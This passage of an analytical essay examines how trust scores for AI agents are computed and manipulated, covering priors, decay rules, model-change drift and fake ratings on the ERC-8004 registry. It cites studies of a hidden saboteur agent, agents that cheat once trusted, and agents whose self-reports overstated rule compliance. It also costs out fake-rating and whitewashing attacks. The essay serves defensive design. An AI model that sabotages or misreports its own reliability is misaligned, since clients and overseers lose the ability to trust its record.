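| Quicknode's score | 0 | 85 | 75 | 84 |
| Wilson lower bound | 0 | 0.566 | 0.774 | 0.936 |
| Beta formula, prior of 16 and 4 | 0.800 | 0.840 | 0.800 | 0.955 |

The lower bound deals well with lucky newcomers. To pass the veteran, a new agent needs 14 successes in a row, and only about 44 of the 1,000 agents that succeed 80% of the time would succeed in all of their first 14 jobs. But the lower bound also ranks agent A below the veteran, which is probably a mistake for a client with one job to hand out. In the mixed market of 100 excellent and 900 mediocre agents, an agent with five successes out of five has an 84% chance of doing its next job well, against 80% for the veteran. The lower bound makes more sense for a client who will commit to one agent for a long time without checking, or who suspects that some of the short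 records are fake.

Miller's code gives untried agents a score of 0, so they rank below an agent that has failed half of 100 jobs, whose lower bound is 0.404. A newcomer needs three successes to pass that agent, but someone must first hire the newcomer from the bottom of the list. If most clients hire from the top, the ranking will largely preserve the order in which agents arrived.

Miller's *Ranking Items With Star Ratings* gives a version for graded ratings that no longer scores an untried agent level with one that has failed at everything. The untried agent is still near the bottom. The method starts every item with one imaginary rating at each level, then computes a lower bound for the average. On a five-star scale, an unrated agent gets 2.05, one with a single five-star rating gets 2.40 and one with a single one-star rating gets 1.74. Agent B, with five stars for each good job and one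 star for each bad one, gets 4.75.

A stronger prior gives newcomers better scores because it starts them at the market's average. In the table, the untried agent ties with the veteran, and agent A's score of 0.840 is almost exactly its expected success rate in the mixed market. In *Bayesian Average Ratings*, Miller (2012) came to recommend a prior-based method as more flexible than the lower bound. However, the best newcomers rise slowly, needing 60 successes in a row to reach 0.95 under this prior, compared with 18 under the uniform one. The operator also has to know a typical agent's success rate.

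If a system withholds an agent's score until it has completed 20 jobs, the agent must find 20 clients willing to hire it without seeing anything about its past behaviour. Showing the count beside the score lets clients decide, but a new agent will still struggle to find work if every client would rather let someone else try it first.

### Giving newcomers a trial

These rankings leave out one benefit of trying an untested agent, which is that the result helps with later choices. A commenter in *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula*, an online discussion of Miller's method, points out that showing a little-seen post on a website gives the site information about it, and that the value of showing it again falls as more readers see it without voting for it. Some learning algorithms therefore rank options by the upper bound of the interval, which is 1 for agent A and 0.986 for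 B. A marketplace could use the upper bound to assign cheap jobs and the lower bound to assign expensive ones.

Small trial jobs reduce the cost of this learning. Suppose a client in the mixed market hires untried agents one at a time, drops each one at its first failure, and stops when one completes 20 jobs in a row. On average the client will try about 15 agents and have about 14 failures, and the agent that passes has an 84% chance of being excellent. If each failure costs the client the full price of the job, the search loses about $144 with $10 jobs and about $14,400 with $1,000 jobs. AbbaBaba, a platform where agents sell services, limits new agents to jobs worth at most $10 and raises the limit as their scores rise, according to its *Agent Trust Score*.

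Trials still turn away good agents. About 46% of the excellent newcomers will fail at least once in 20 jobs, and the client will drop them. If the client allowed one failure, 88% of the excellent newcomers would pass, but 41% of all the agents that passed would be mediocre. Success at $10 jobs may also be a poor guide to performance on $10,000 jobs, especially if the agent's owner is waiting for the larger jobs to cheat.

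It's also unclear who should pay for the trials. The client who runs the search bears the losses, and if the results are public, everyone else can use them for free. A client who already employs agent B has little reason to search unless a newcomer might be cheaper or faster. The marketplace may therefore have to pay, perhaps out of its fees.

A newcomer can also be required to put up money. Chishti and colleagues suggest higher stakes for new agents, along with sandboxed tasks and demonstration tasks, and say experiments are still needed to find the right balance between protecting clients and admitting newcomers. A $100 stake that the agent forfeits when it fails costs an excellent agent $3 a job on average and a mediocre one $20, so it discourages the mediocre agent more. But stakes also exclude good agents whose owners have no money to put up, and honest agents lose money when a judge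 wrongly marks good work as bad.

A neutral starting score gives an agent some trust before anyone has observed its behaviour. Pico explains in *How We Score AI Agent Trust (And Why Behavioral Consistency Beats Identity)* that AgentLair starts agents at 30 out of 100 instead of 0 because an agent without a history is unknown, not necessarily malicious. Pico's own agent had a score of 45 after seven weeks and 7,468 observations, so a new agent starts only 15 points behind it.

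But an owner can throw away a bad record. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes agents that build up a reputation, sacrifice it for one large gain and return under a new identity. Registering with AgentLair takes a single command, so an owner has little reason to keep an agent whose score has fallen below 30. If half of all new registrations in the mixed market were returning failed agents that succeed only 50% of the time, the average success rate of newcomers would fall from 82% to 66%. The marketplace would have to lower the starting score to keep it accurate, which would put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

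Making new identities expensive would discourage this, but registering an agent on the Base or Mantle networks currently costs a few cents, according to Quicknode's *FAQ*. *Internet 3.0* instead lets the operator of a ranking give newcomers with outside certificates a larger starting share. That helps honest newcomers only if they can afford a certificate and the certifier has tested something that matters to clients.

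## Old evidence and agents that change

An agent's record can go out of date while its score and confidence value stay the same. The most obvious cause is a change of model, but the agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt (its standing instructions), its tools, its memory, the owner who controls all of these, and the kind of work it gets.

### A new model under an old name

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, measured the effect of changing only an agent's model. They gave three open-weight models the same persona, rules and memories of resisting pressure. They then presented each model with 96 workplace dilemmas from 12 regulated fields and challenged its decisions in follow-up messages.

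Gemma complied with the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Running the same model twice changed its compliance rate by less than 1 point. Swapping Gemma and GLM changed the rate by 3.3 points. Swapping Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5 points, which was only just statistically significant, and swapping GLM and DeepSeek made no measurable difference. An agent that moved from Gemma to GLM would break the rules more than twice as often, in 6.2% of runs instead of 2.9%.

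The agents' self-reports would not have revealed any of this, because they contained statements of strong commitment to the rules in every run, for all three models. Removing the persona and memories cut Gemma's compliance to 91.2% but did not significantly change the other two models' compliance, so an operator can't assume that a prompt change that was harmless on one model will be harmless on another.

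A newer release of the same model can also behave differently. *The Moving Target* (2026) ran 200 trust-related test items on successive releases of four open model families, and scores moved by 6 to 9 points on average between releases. The paper tested chat models rather than working agents, but its advice to report the exact version and test date beside a score, and to test again after each new release, applies to both.

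Sometimes the owner doesn't know about the change either. FINOS's *Silent model version, prompt, and deployment drift*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to financial software, warns that providers retrain models or change default settings without notice. Fixing the exact model version, the usual defence, may not be enough. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate other agents. An effect that was strong in May 2026 was absent from all eight repeat runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent update, which is an inference from one case. If this is right, a trust score that relies on a model as judge could also shift when the agent hasn't changed.

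The owner of an agent on a public registry may have a reason not to disclose changes to it. *The Shape-Shifting Agent* (Antoine, 2026) describes an auditing agent that earns a high ERC-8004 score with an expensive model, after which its owner switches to a cheap one while the score and price stay the same. A proposed extension, ERC-8172, would make owners announce a change to the agent's registration file and wait before it took effect. But each contract sets its own delay, which can be zero, and an owner can change the software behind the agent's web address without changing the file.

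### Which changes should void a record

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that an agent remains the same agent when its model is replaced, provided that its identity, memory and code carry over. This rule is sensible for a user who wants an assistant to finish what it started. A trust score needs a narrower rule, because past jobs matter only if they still help predict how the agent will perform on the next one.

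*Recursive Governance* (2026) sets the strictest published rule for handling a model change. It describes a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a baseline recorded under an approved model. When the provider releases a new version, the operator must suspend the agent, discard the baseline and build a new one, and the agent returns only after passing validation again. Agents in the top two tiers can't get a waiver. This is safe but disruptive, since the agent would stop working each time the provider released a new version.

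Voiding the whole record also throws away some information, since most of B's reliability may come from careful prompts and good booking tools, which would survive a change of model. The calculation that limited how much a newcomer could borrow from its developer's other agents also applies here. If a change of model typically moves an agent's success rate by about 3 percentage points, roughly the difference between Gemma and the other two, B's 200 jobs count as about 31 jobs under the new model. If it typically moves the rate by 8 points, they count as three or four. An operator who has already been through several updates can estimate the typical change from its own agents.

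When an agent gains a new tool, its record still applies to jobs that don't use the tool, but it has no record on jobs that do. An agent's memory changes a little with every job, so gradually discounting old evidence fits better than discarding everything before a set date. A change of owner is the strongest case for starting the record from zero. *Tempting the Agent* argues that reputation disciplines an agent most when the agent's identity is tied to someone who bears the consequences of its misconduct. Someone who buys a well-rated agent also gets a score they didn't earn.

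When an agent moves to different work, its record should be split by type of work rather than discarded. Suppose B failed 2 of its 190 rail-ticket jobs and 4 of its 10 multi-city flight jobs. Its overall success rate is still 97%, but its rate for flights is 60%, with a Wilson lower bound of 0.31. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, note that the reliability of language-model agents varies with the prompt, the tools and the task. Sato, however, computes one score per agent across all its work. Sato suggests that after an incident an investigator might ask whether the agent's judgement was poor on this kind of work and good on others, but a single score doesn't show that.

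*Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) keeps a score for each skill and another for the agent as a whole. Each time the agent presents a skill, its overall score moves part of the way towards that skill's score. If each update keeps nine-tenths of the old value, an agent with an overall score of 0.95 that presents a skill scored at 0.5 five times in a row would fall to 0.77, even though it had not become worse at anything. A client should therefore use the skill's score where there is one.

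### The forgetting factor

Many changes to agents are unannounced, so designers often give all evidence less weight as it ages. They can do this with a forgetting factor, a multiplier below 1 that the system applies to the accumulated counts before adding each new observation. With a factor of 0.9, the latest job counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and a job 50 places back as 0.005.

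If each new job multiplies the weight of older outcomes by 0.9, the good outcomes of an agent that never fails add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which approaches 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The beta formula then gives the agent a score of at most 11/12, or 0.917. It would have 0.907 after 20 jobs and 0.917 after 2,000. Its uncertainty in subjective logic can't fall below 2/12, or 0.167, the level an agent without forgetting reaches after ten jobs. A client who required a score of 0.95 would reject every agent, including one that never fails.

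The total weight of 10 slightly understates how much evidence the record contains. A weighted average of this kind varies by chance about as much as a plain average of 19 jobs, because the effective number of observations is the square of the total weight (100) divided by the sum of the squared weights (5.26). Using 10 in the formula is therefore cautious. But the effective number can't rise above 19, however many more jobs the agent does.

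The result depends on what counts as a step. Agent C makes about 25 tool calls per session, so if the system applied the 0.9 decay factor after every call, the latest session would carry 93% of the weight.

Sarker and colleagues applied a factor of 0.9 once per game in their negotiation experiments with a hidden saboteur. They also scaled each game's good and bad counts to add up to one, so an agent that reported ten incidents had no more influence on the score than an agent that reported one. Afterwards they recalculated the scores from the logged counts with other factors. The table shows their results, averaged over all models and conditions, and the limits each factor imposes.

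| Forgetting factor | Most evidence possible | Highest beta score | Saboteur ranked last | Average gap between honest agents and saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 86.5% | 0.178 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.81 | 89.8% | 0.218 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.917 | 91.0% | 0.271 |
| 1 (no forgetting) | no limit | 1 | 89.8% | 0.296 |

The factor of 0.9 identified the saboteur most often, but by only 1.2 points over no forgetting at all, and with a smaller gap in the scores. Faster forgetting did worse on both measures because it left too little evidence to outweigh the prior. The saboteur had the same goal in all twenty games, so the experiment mostly measures the harm of forgetting when no agent changes and provides little evidence of its benefit when one does. Sarker and colleagues also didn't rerun the negotiations with the other factors, so the results leave out any effect the altered scores would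 have had on the agents' behaviour.

### Decay by the calendar

A factor applied per job does not change an idle agent's record, so some systems reduce scores over time instead. Sato sets a default half-life for each of the five scores: 30 days for effectiveness and precision, 45 for judgement and adaptability, and 60 for self-assessment. After one half-life without new evidence, the gap between the score and the baseline of 0.5 must shrink by at least half. If it shrinks by exactly half each time, an effectiveness score of 0.95 falls to 0.725 after 30 idle days, 0.613 after 60 and 0.556 after 90.

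Sato gives self-assessment the longest half-life because it is a stable property of an agent's design. But designs can change abruptly. If the owner replaced the model yesterday, a 30-day half-life has removed only about 2% of the gap. Meanwhile, an agent that sat unchanged for three months has lost most of its good score. Some loss while an agent is idle is reasonable, because airlines redesign their booking systems and an unchanged agent may no longer be able to use them.

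Sato's version reduces the score over time but not the number of sessions, which the confidence value depends on. An agent with 200 good sessions that then sits idle for five months would therefore show a score of about 0.51 with high confidence, much like an agent that has failed half of 200 jobs. Sato partly addresses this by requiring the system to tell a human, before a new mandate, when decay has reduced a score to more than 0.2 below its peak.

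Reducing the counts avoids the problem. With the same 30-day half-life, B's 194 good and 6 bad outcomes would shrink to about 6.1 and 0.2 after five months. The beta score would be 0.86 and the uncertainty 0.24, so a client would see that B is probably good but that there is little recent evidence.

Sato's rules also restart the decay at every new signal, but they do not specify whether the score then continues from its reduced value or its old one. If an implementation stores the old score and computes decay only from the date of the last signal, one trivial session after a year's absence would undo all the decay.

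The shape of the decay curve also affects how much weight old evidence keeps. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026), which scores the routes that agents use to reach web services, sets freshness at 1/(1 + d/30), where d is the number of days since the last update. Freshness falls to one half after 30 days, as it would with a 30-day half-life, but after 270 days it is still 10%, compared with 0.2% for the half-life. Hood requires a timestamp on every score, so the relying party can decide whether it is too old.

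### Repairing a bad record by doing nothing

Two of Sato's decay rules contradict each other when a score is below the baseline. One prevents any score from rising without new evidence, and the other makes a low score drift up towards 0.5. For example, if an effectiveness score starts at 0.2 and the agent is idle for 30 days, the first rule keeps the score at or below 0.2, while the second, combined with the half-life, requires it to be at least 0.35.

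If an implementer chooses the drift, owners can repair an agent's bad record simply by leaving it idle. The agent's score would rise from 0.2 to 0.35, then 0.425, then 0.463 over three idle months. If the operator reviews the authority of any agent that scores below 0.4, this one would rise above the threshold after 48 idle days. Sato's bar on promotions after a strongly negative event lasts 30 days, so it would have expired by then too. The agent still couldn't gain authority by idling if the threshold for promotion is above 0.5.

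Letting low scores drift back up makes some sense, because old failures become less informative over time, just as old successes do. A neutral estimate may be the best prediction for an agent that nobody has watched for a year. An owner who can register a new agent at 0.5 also has no reason to keep one stuck at 0.2. But Sato's scores mainly guide decisions about authority within one operator's system, where starting again is harder. The ban on rising is the better rule there, so the half-life should apply only to scores above the baseline. An agent with a low score could then recover by doing supervised or low-value work.

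Other designs have the same weakness. Sarker and colleagues applied their factor even after games that produced no evidence, so the score of an agent that nobody reported on would drift back to 0.5. In *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, a tool loses points when its recommended settings move away from the operator's approved baseline. The penalty returns to zero when the operator acknowledges it, or after a set period in quarantine, even if nobody has examined the tool.

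### What quick forgetting loses

Suppose B's owner moves it to a cheaper model, which cuts its success rate from 97% to 80%. Without forgetting, B's beta score after 50 more jobs would be about 0.93, and few clients would notice the change. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score would be about 0.75, close to the new success rate.

The same factor would erase a grave failure just as fast. If an agent with a clean record leaks a passport scan and the system counts the leak as 100 bad outcomes, the score drops to 0.09. After 50 uneventful fare lookups it is back at 0.88, although nobody has fixed the cause of the leak. A factor close enough to 1 to keep the leak in the score for thousands of jobs would make the score respond far too slowly to the change of model.

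Designers can get some of both by treating good and bad evidence differently. *AgentCap* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do while they run, starts each agent at 0.8. A normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, and an anomaly removes 30% of the score. Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. The agent loses permission to write data after the second anomaly and all its permissions after the third. After a single anomaly, it needs 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8.

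These rules can restrict an agent quickly, but the score they produce is not an estimate of its reliability. If the system never intervened, an agent with anomalies in 3% of its actions would average about 0.52, and one with anomalies in 0.1% would average 0.97. The settings were also largely a matter of choice. When the designers varied them across 23 configurations, the number of anomalies needed to isolate an agent ranged from 1 to 10. Even under these rules, a few hundred normal outcomes after a leak bring the score close to 1 again.

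*SuperLocalMemory* (2026), which protects a memory store shared by several agents, also weighs bad signals more heavily than good ones, but makes every signal count for less as the agent's history grows. Agents start at 1.0 and lose write access below 0.3. A new agent loses access after 27 pieces of flagged content in a row, while an agent with 1,000 earlier signals and a score still at 1.0 loses it after about 290. This damping keeps the score stable for an agent that hasn't changed, but it also lets an agent that has changed for the worse keep its access for longer.

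### Testing for a change

Instead of steadily discounting old evidence, a system can keep the whole record and look for signs that the agent has changed. If the operator knows about an update, it can run the old and new versions on the same requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests on which the two versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or asking a human. A difference is worth reviewing but isn't necessarily a fault, since the new version may be better. The measure misses a changed answer of the same type, such as a wrong fare in place of a right one, so operators need a separate check of correctness. Language models also vary from run to run, so Kang and colleagues count a difference between two models as drift only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same model.

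A variant of Wald's sequential test can detect unannounced changes from live jobs. It tracks how many times more likely the recent record is at a failure rate of 20% than at 3%. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.20/0.03, or 6.67, and each success by 0.80/0.97, or 0.82. Whenever the ratio falls below 1, the system resets it to 1, so that years of good work can't delay the alarm. If the alarm is set at 100, three failures within eight jobs trigger it. An agent whose success rate has dropped to 80% would trigger it after about 20 jobs on average, and one still at 97% would trigger it falsely less than once in 1,000 jobs. Until the alarm goes off, the agent's 200 jobs keep their full weight.

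Like the alarm, language models seem to respond to clusters of failures. In the verification game of *Trust Between AI Agents*, some models watched a partner for much longer after two failures in a row than after two spread far apart, even though the spread-out schedule contained the more recent failure. After adjacent failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the partner that had failed, compared with 24% after scattered ones. A forgetting factor would usually penalise the spread-out failures more, because it gives recent failures the most weight. The models' reaction is sensible to the extent that a cluster suggests something has broken, though in the game the partner went back to being reliable.

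Smaller changes take far longer to detect. Even an alarm designed to detect a rise in the failure rate from 3% to 6%, about the difference between Gemma and GLM, would need several hundred live jobs to do so. Replaying old requests is quicker if the operator knows there has been an update. Neither method will reveal a change in time for a failure that happens once in several thousand jobs, so a passport leak should stay on the record until somebody has found its cause and tested the repair.

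## Faked observations and what they cost

A system can apply every formula above correctly and still produce a wrong score if somebody invented the observations.

The simplest way to fake observations is for an owner to rate its own agent from a second account. Suppose an agent has done 8 good jobs and 2 bad ones, and its owner opens ten more accounts and reports a good job from each. The agent's beta score rises from 0.75 to 0.86, and its confidence value rises too. Accounts that one party controls but presents as independent are called Sybil identities.

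Two owners can also praise each other's agents, as two of the men selling the fake painting on eBay did. A ban on rating one's own agent doesn't stop this, and the praise may follow real jobs that the agents bought from each other for a few cents. In systems that give more weight to raters with good scores, each owner's praise also makes the other's ratings count for more.

Fake ratings can also hurt a competitor. If somebody reports 20 failures that never happened, agent B's beta score falls from 0.965 to 0.878, which is lower than the score of a newcomer that succeeded at all seven of its jobs. Twenty invented successes would have raised B's score only to 0.968.

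### A registry that almost anyone can write to

The best evidence on faked ratings comes from the ERC-8004 standard, because its ratings are public and permanent. It defines three registries, each a program on a blockchain. The identity registry gives an agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores ratings. The validation registry is for checks by independent parties, such as someone who re-runs the job.

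A rating has a number, up to two tags for what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with more detail, which can include proof that the rater paid the agent. A rater can withdraw a rating, but the registry marks it as withdrawn instead of deleting it. Anyone can attach a reply, for instance to show that the client got a refund.

The registry rejects ratings from an agent's owner and from accounts that the owner has authorised to operate it. Any other account can rate an agent without having used it. Ethereum's earlier drafts required the agent's permission. In the first, from August 2025, an agent gave a client permission to rate it by accepting the client's job, and a later draft required the agent's signed permission for every rating. Commenters on Ethereum's discussion forum argued for dropping the requirement because it discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil identities.

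They were right that the permission couldn't prevent self-praise, since an owner can sign permissions for its own second accounts. But it did keep strangers from posting bad ratings, and the version that went live has no such protection. A developer who had built a trial version proposed on Ethereum's forum that agents should be able to withdraw the permission when a relationship went bad, but this would have let an agent block ratings from the clients with the most to complain about.

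### What 155,300 ratings contained

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every rating on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from the launch of the registries until 13 May 2026. The validation registry was not yet running on any of them. The paper sets four conditions for the plain average of an agent's ratings to work as a trust score, and the ratings registry met none of them. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. Nobody must be able to move the average at will with a few hostile ratings. Each rating must reflect a real interaction that others can check. Manipulating the average must cost more than it brings in.

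The table gives the main results. Flagged reviewers are accounts that the paper links to a coordinated group because the same party appears to have funded them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
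| Median cost of moving an agent's average to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the last row (15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%), but those in the table match its counts of agents.

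Many of the rated agents may never have done any work. Only 3% of all registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no link to a registration file at the end of the period, so a client who found them through the registry would have had no service to call.

OB-David's separate count in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* covers Ethereum up to 9 June 2026. About 95% of registered agents had no rater. Of the 1,652 that had at least one, 1,473 had exactly one, and only 35 had more than four. Agents rarely rated one another. Almost every score on that network therefore rests on four or fewer raters, even before any dishonest ratings are excluded.

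### One average for many scales

The registry lets each rater decide what a rating means. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. Another 2,946 ratings, tagged "trade", were all 0, and 957 tagged "miner-vouch" were all 1, which presumably means yes. An agent with four vouches of 1 and one quality rating of 90 has an average of 18.8, even though nobody has complained about it.

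Filtering by tag doesn't always solve this. Nineteen Ethereum ratings with the tag "review" had a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, so some raters apparently used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* recommends multiplying stars by 20 before publishing them. If a site forgets to do this, its perfect 5 becomes 5 out of 100.

Xiong and colleagues propose a public list of tags that fixes each tag's unit, range and direction, with the registry rejecting values outside the range. This would clear up confusion among honest raters, but an attacker could still send fake ratings in the correct format.

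If the averages measured an agent's quality, an agent registered on two networks should have similar scores on both. The paper found 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and their scores on the two networks were uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.05). The test is weak because nearly all these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to correlate. Scores varied more among the 28 agents rated on both Ethereum and Base, and the correlation there was 0.14 and not significant.

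### How few ratings it takes

The registry accepts any number up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, so a single rating can set an agent's average to almost any value. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a new rating of (n + 1)τ − nm changes the average to τ. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to 0.

Limiting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 prevents this, and Quicknode's score already ignores anything outside that range. An attacker then needs more ratings. If k ratings at the maximum value, vmax, join n ratings averaging m, the new average is (nm + k × vmax) / (n + k). Setting this equal to a threshold τ and solving for k gives

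k = n(τ − m) / (vmax − τ)

rounded up to a whole number. An agent with 10 ratings averaging 80 needs 10 × 10 / 10, or 10, perfect ratings to reach 90. It needs 30 to reach 95 and 190 to reach 99, so a threshold close to the maximum is harder to fake.

The cost of the attack rises only in proportion to the number of honest ratings an agent already has. An agent with 1,000 honest ratings averaging 80 needs 1,000 fake ratings of 100 to reach 90. Those cost $2.70 in fees on Base and $55 on Ethereum at the median fee. For the attack to cost $1,000 on Base, the agent would need about 370,000 honest ratings. Minimum counts and confidence values don't prevent this, because fake ratings count towards both.

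Pushing a good agent below a threshold takes fewer fake ratings than raising a weaker one to it. If an agent has 1,000 ratings averaging 95, 56 ratings of 0 are enough to bring it below 90. Raising an agent with 1,000 ratings from 85 to 90 takes 500 perfect ones. Both agents start 5 points from the threshold, but a zero is 90 points below it, while a perfect rating is only 10 points above it.

Most agents have so few ratings that the formula hardly matters. For tags that seem to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on all three networks needed one perfect rating to reach 90, and 68% to 88% needed five or fewer. The median cost of manipulation in the table is therefore the fee for a single rating. An attacker who opens a new account to submit it must also fund that account.

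The paper found that the median agent on Base with attributable payments had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of the attack. This ratio overstates the profit because it uses an agent's past income rather than the income a better score would add, and the paper did not test whether clients choose agents by score. The ratio also leaves out payments that couldn't be assigned to one agent. But a fake rating costs a quarter of a cent, so it pays for itself if it brings in even 1% of that $0.70.

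### Ratings with no job behind them

Xiong and colleagues checked the file attached to each rating for a payment record or a reference to a task, and almost no ratings had either. The highest share with a payment record was 0.6%, on Base, and the highest share with a task reference was 1.2%, on Ethereum.

A rating without evidence of payment can still be genuine. Some agents are free, and some clients may pay by other means or from another account. Under SATI's guide, monitoring services are expected to test regularly whether agents are reachable and publish the results as ratings, and those services wouldn't be paying customers.

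The paper also checked payments directly on Base. Agents there often use x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a USDC transfer of the type that x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The check was lenient because it counted payments to any recipient, not just to the agent being rated.

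Payment records didn't seem to separate reliable ratings from unreliable ones. On Base, flagged reviewers gave 713 of the 770 ratings with a payment record (92.6%), the same share as for ratings without one. The paper concludes that the payment field is worthless because nobody verifies it and a rater can enter anything.

Another result in the paper makes this less clear. It found that 669 of the Base ratings carried the code of an x402 payment, and that 668 of those payments went to one account, which belongs to the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace that holds the client's money until the job is finished. So at least 611 of the flagged ratings point to a real payment. The raters may have copied the codes from other people's payments, one party may have been paying itself through the marketplace, or the paper may have flagged real customers.

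### Accounts with the same first funder

A new blockchain account needs some of the network's currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose funding chains led back to the same account, and linked groups across the three networks. They ignored cases where the first funder was a program instead of an ordinary account.

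Some of the groups look obviously automated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. This group wrote about three-quarters of all the ratings on the network. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100.

On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts. Each gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the accounts then did nothing more. The operator sent the money through a program, so the funding rule would not have flagged the accounts by their link to the operator. The paper found them by a separate search.

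The effect on scores also differed between networks. Among Ethereum agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the average by a median of 11 points, and by 15.9 points for agents with a valid file and a declared service. This is consistent with owners promoting the agents that clients might hire. On BNB Smart Chain, removing flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 9.1 points. Sabotage could explain this, but so could a program that gives everyone 70s, since it would lower the scores of agents that other reviewers rated 90 or higher.

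The funding rule can also link strangers. When customers withdraw currency from an exchange to new accounts, the exchange account that pays them becomes their first funder. The paper doesn't mention excluding exchange accounts. If 40 of an agent's 100 honest clients had first received funds from the same exchange account, the rule would treat them as one campaign. It would also add anyone those 40 had funded, because it follows the chain of funding backwards. A platform that opens and funds accounts for its users would cause the same error.

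The risk of flagging honest reviewers is probably highest on Base, which the exchange Coinbase launched and where the rule flagged the most reviewers. The evidence for BNB Smart Chain is much stronger, since 20 accounts wrote most of the ratings there and the honesty of the other 56 reviewers matters little. The 80 accounts on Base wrote fewer than 1% of that network's ratings. The paper reports that its largest groups reuse the same scores and tags, but not how many of the flagged reviewers on Base belong to groups that behave alike. A fairer test would exclude known exchange accounts and flag a group only if its members also rated the same agents at about the same time. Until somebody runs that test, 90.6% is better read as the share of reviewers on Base who might be coordinated.

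### Why the standard leaves filtering to its users

The ERC-8004 specification warns that Sybil identities can inflate the reputation of fake agents. It describes the standard's contribution as making ratings public in a common format. Other parties are supposed to build the scoring systems, for example ones that rate the reviewers. A post on Ethereum's forum defending the design argued that nobody would make a decision based on a single rating, and that people would always combine ratings and weight them by who gave them. According to RNWY, which publishes its own trust scores, ERC-8004 co-author Davide Crapis spoke in February 2026 of independent services that would monitor agents.

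There is a reasonable argument for leaving filters out of the blockchain program. A bank and a hobbyist need different filters, and a built-in filter is public and hard to change once attackers have found a way round it. A participant on Ethereum's forum rejected mandatory deposits on similar grounds, saying that people could add deposit schemes on top of the standard and choose the ones that suited them.

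The weakness is that many developers will use whatever is easiest. The function that returns an agent's average requires a list of the reviewers to include, so that callers have to think about whom they trust. But another function returns a list of everyone who has rated the agent, and a developer can simply pass that list to the first. Xiong and colleagues also found that the expected services for rating reviewers did not yet exist, and that other scoring services still depended on ratings that are easy to fake.

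### Making fake ratings cost more

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes but have not tested them. One is to require each rating to refer to a real payment or a verified task. This would work well against unfair bad ratings. A competitor who wanted to post 56 ratings of zero against an agent that charges $10 per job would have to buy 56 jobs from it, paying the victim $560.

Proof of payment does much less to prevent owners from rating their own agents, because an owner who hires its own agent gets back everything except the fees. If a marketplace keeps 5% of each payment, ten fake ratings for $10 jobs cost the owner $5, and the owner can pay even less by listing a job for one cent. Weighting each rating by the amount paid removes the advantage of one-cent jobs. The cost of inflating a score then depends on the marketplace's commission, so an owner who wants to match $1,000 of honest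 business has to pay $50.

The check is also harder than it sounds. The paper suggests verifying that the reviewer paid the agent's registered account before rating it, but this would have rejected the 668 payments made through the marketplace, which never paid an agent at its registered address in the data.

Another recommendation is to replace the mean with a median, or with a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest ratings. If an agent has 100 honest ratings of 80 and 40 fake ones of 100, its mean is 85.7 but its median is still 80. The median resists fakes only while they are in the minority, so if more than 90% of the ratings on Base are fake, it would reflect the fake ratings. It also discards useful information when clients give 100 for a good job and 0 for a bad one. Every agent that succeeds more than half the time then has a median of 100, so agent B would tie with an agent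 that fails 40% of its jobs. Once the range is limited, an ordinary mean works better for these ratings.

The paper also proposes capping each reviewer's influence. On Base, one account had rated the same agent up to 1,181 times, and a cap would count those ratings as one. An attacker can get around this by opening more accounts, so the cap would have to apply to whoever controls them. Xiong and colleagues suggest applying it to each group of accounts with a common funder and barring an owner's group from rating the owner's agents.

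If the cap covers exchange accounts, thousands of honest customers share one vote, but if it exempts them, an attacker can fund each fake account with a separate withdrawal from an exchange and look like thousands of honest customers.

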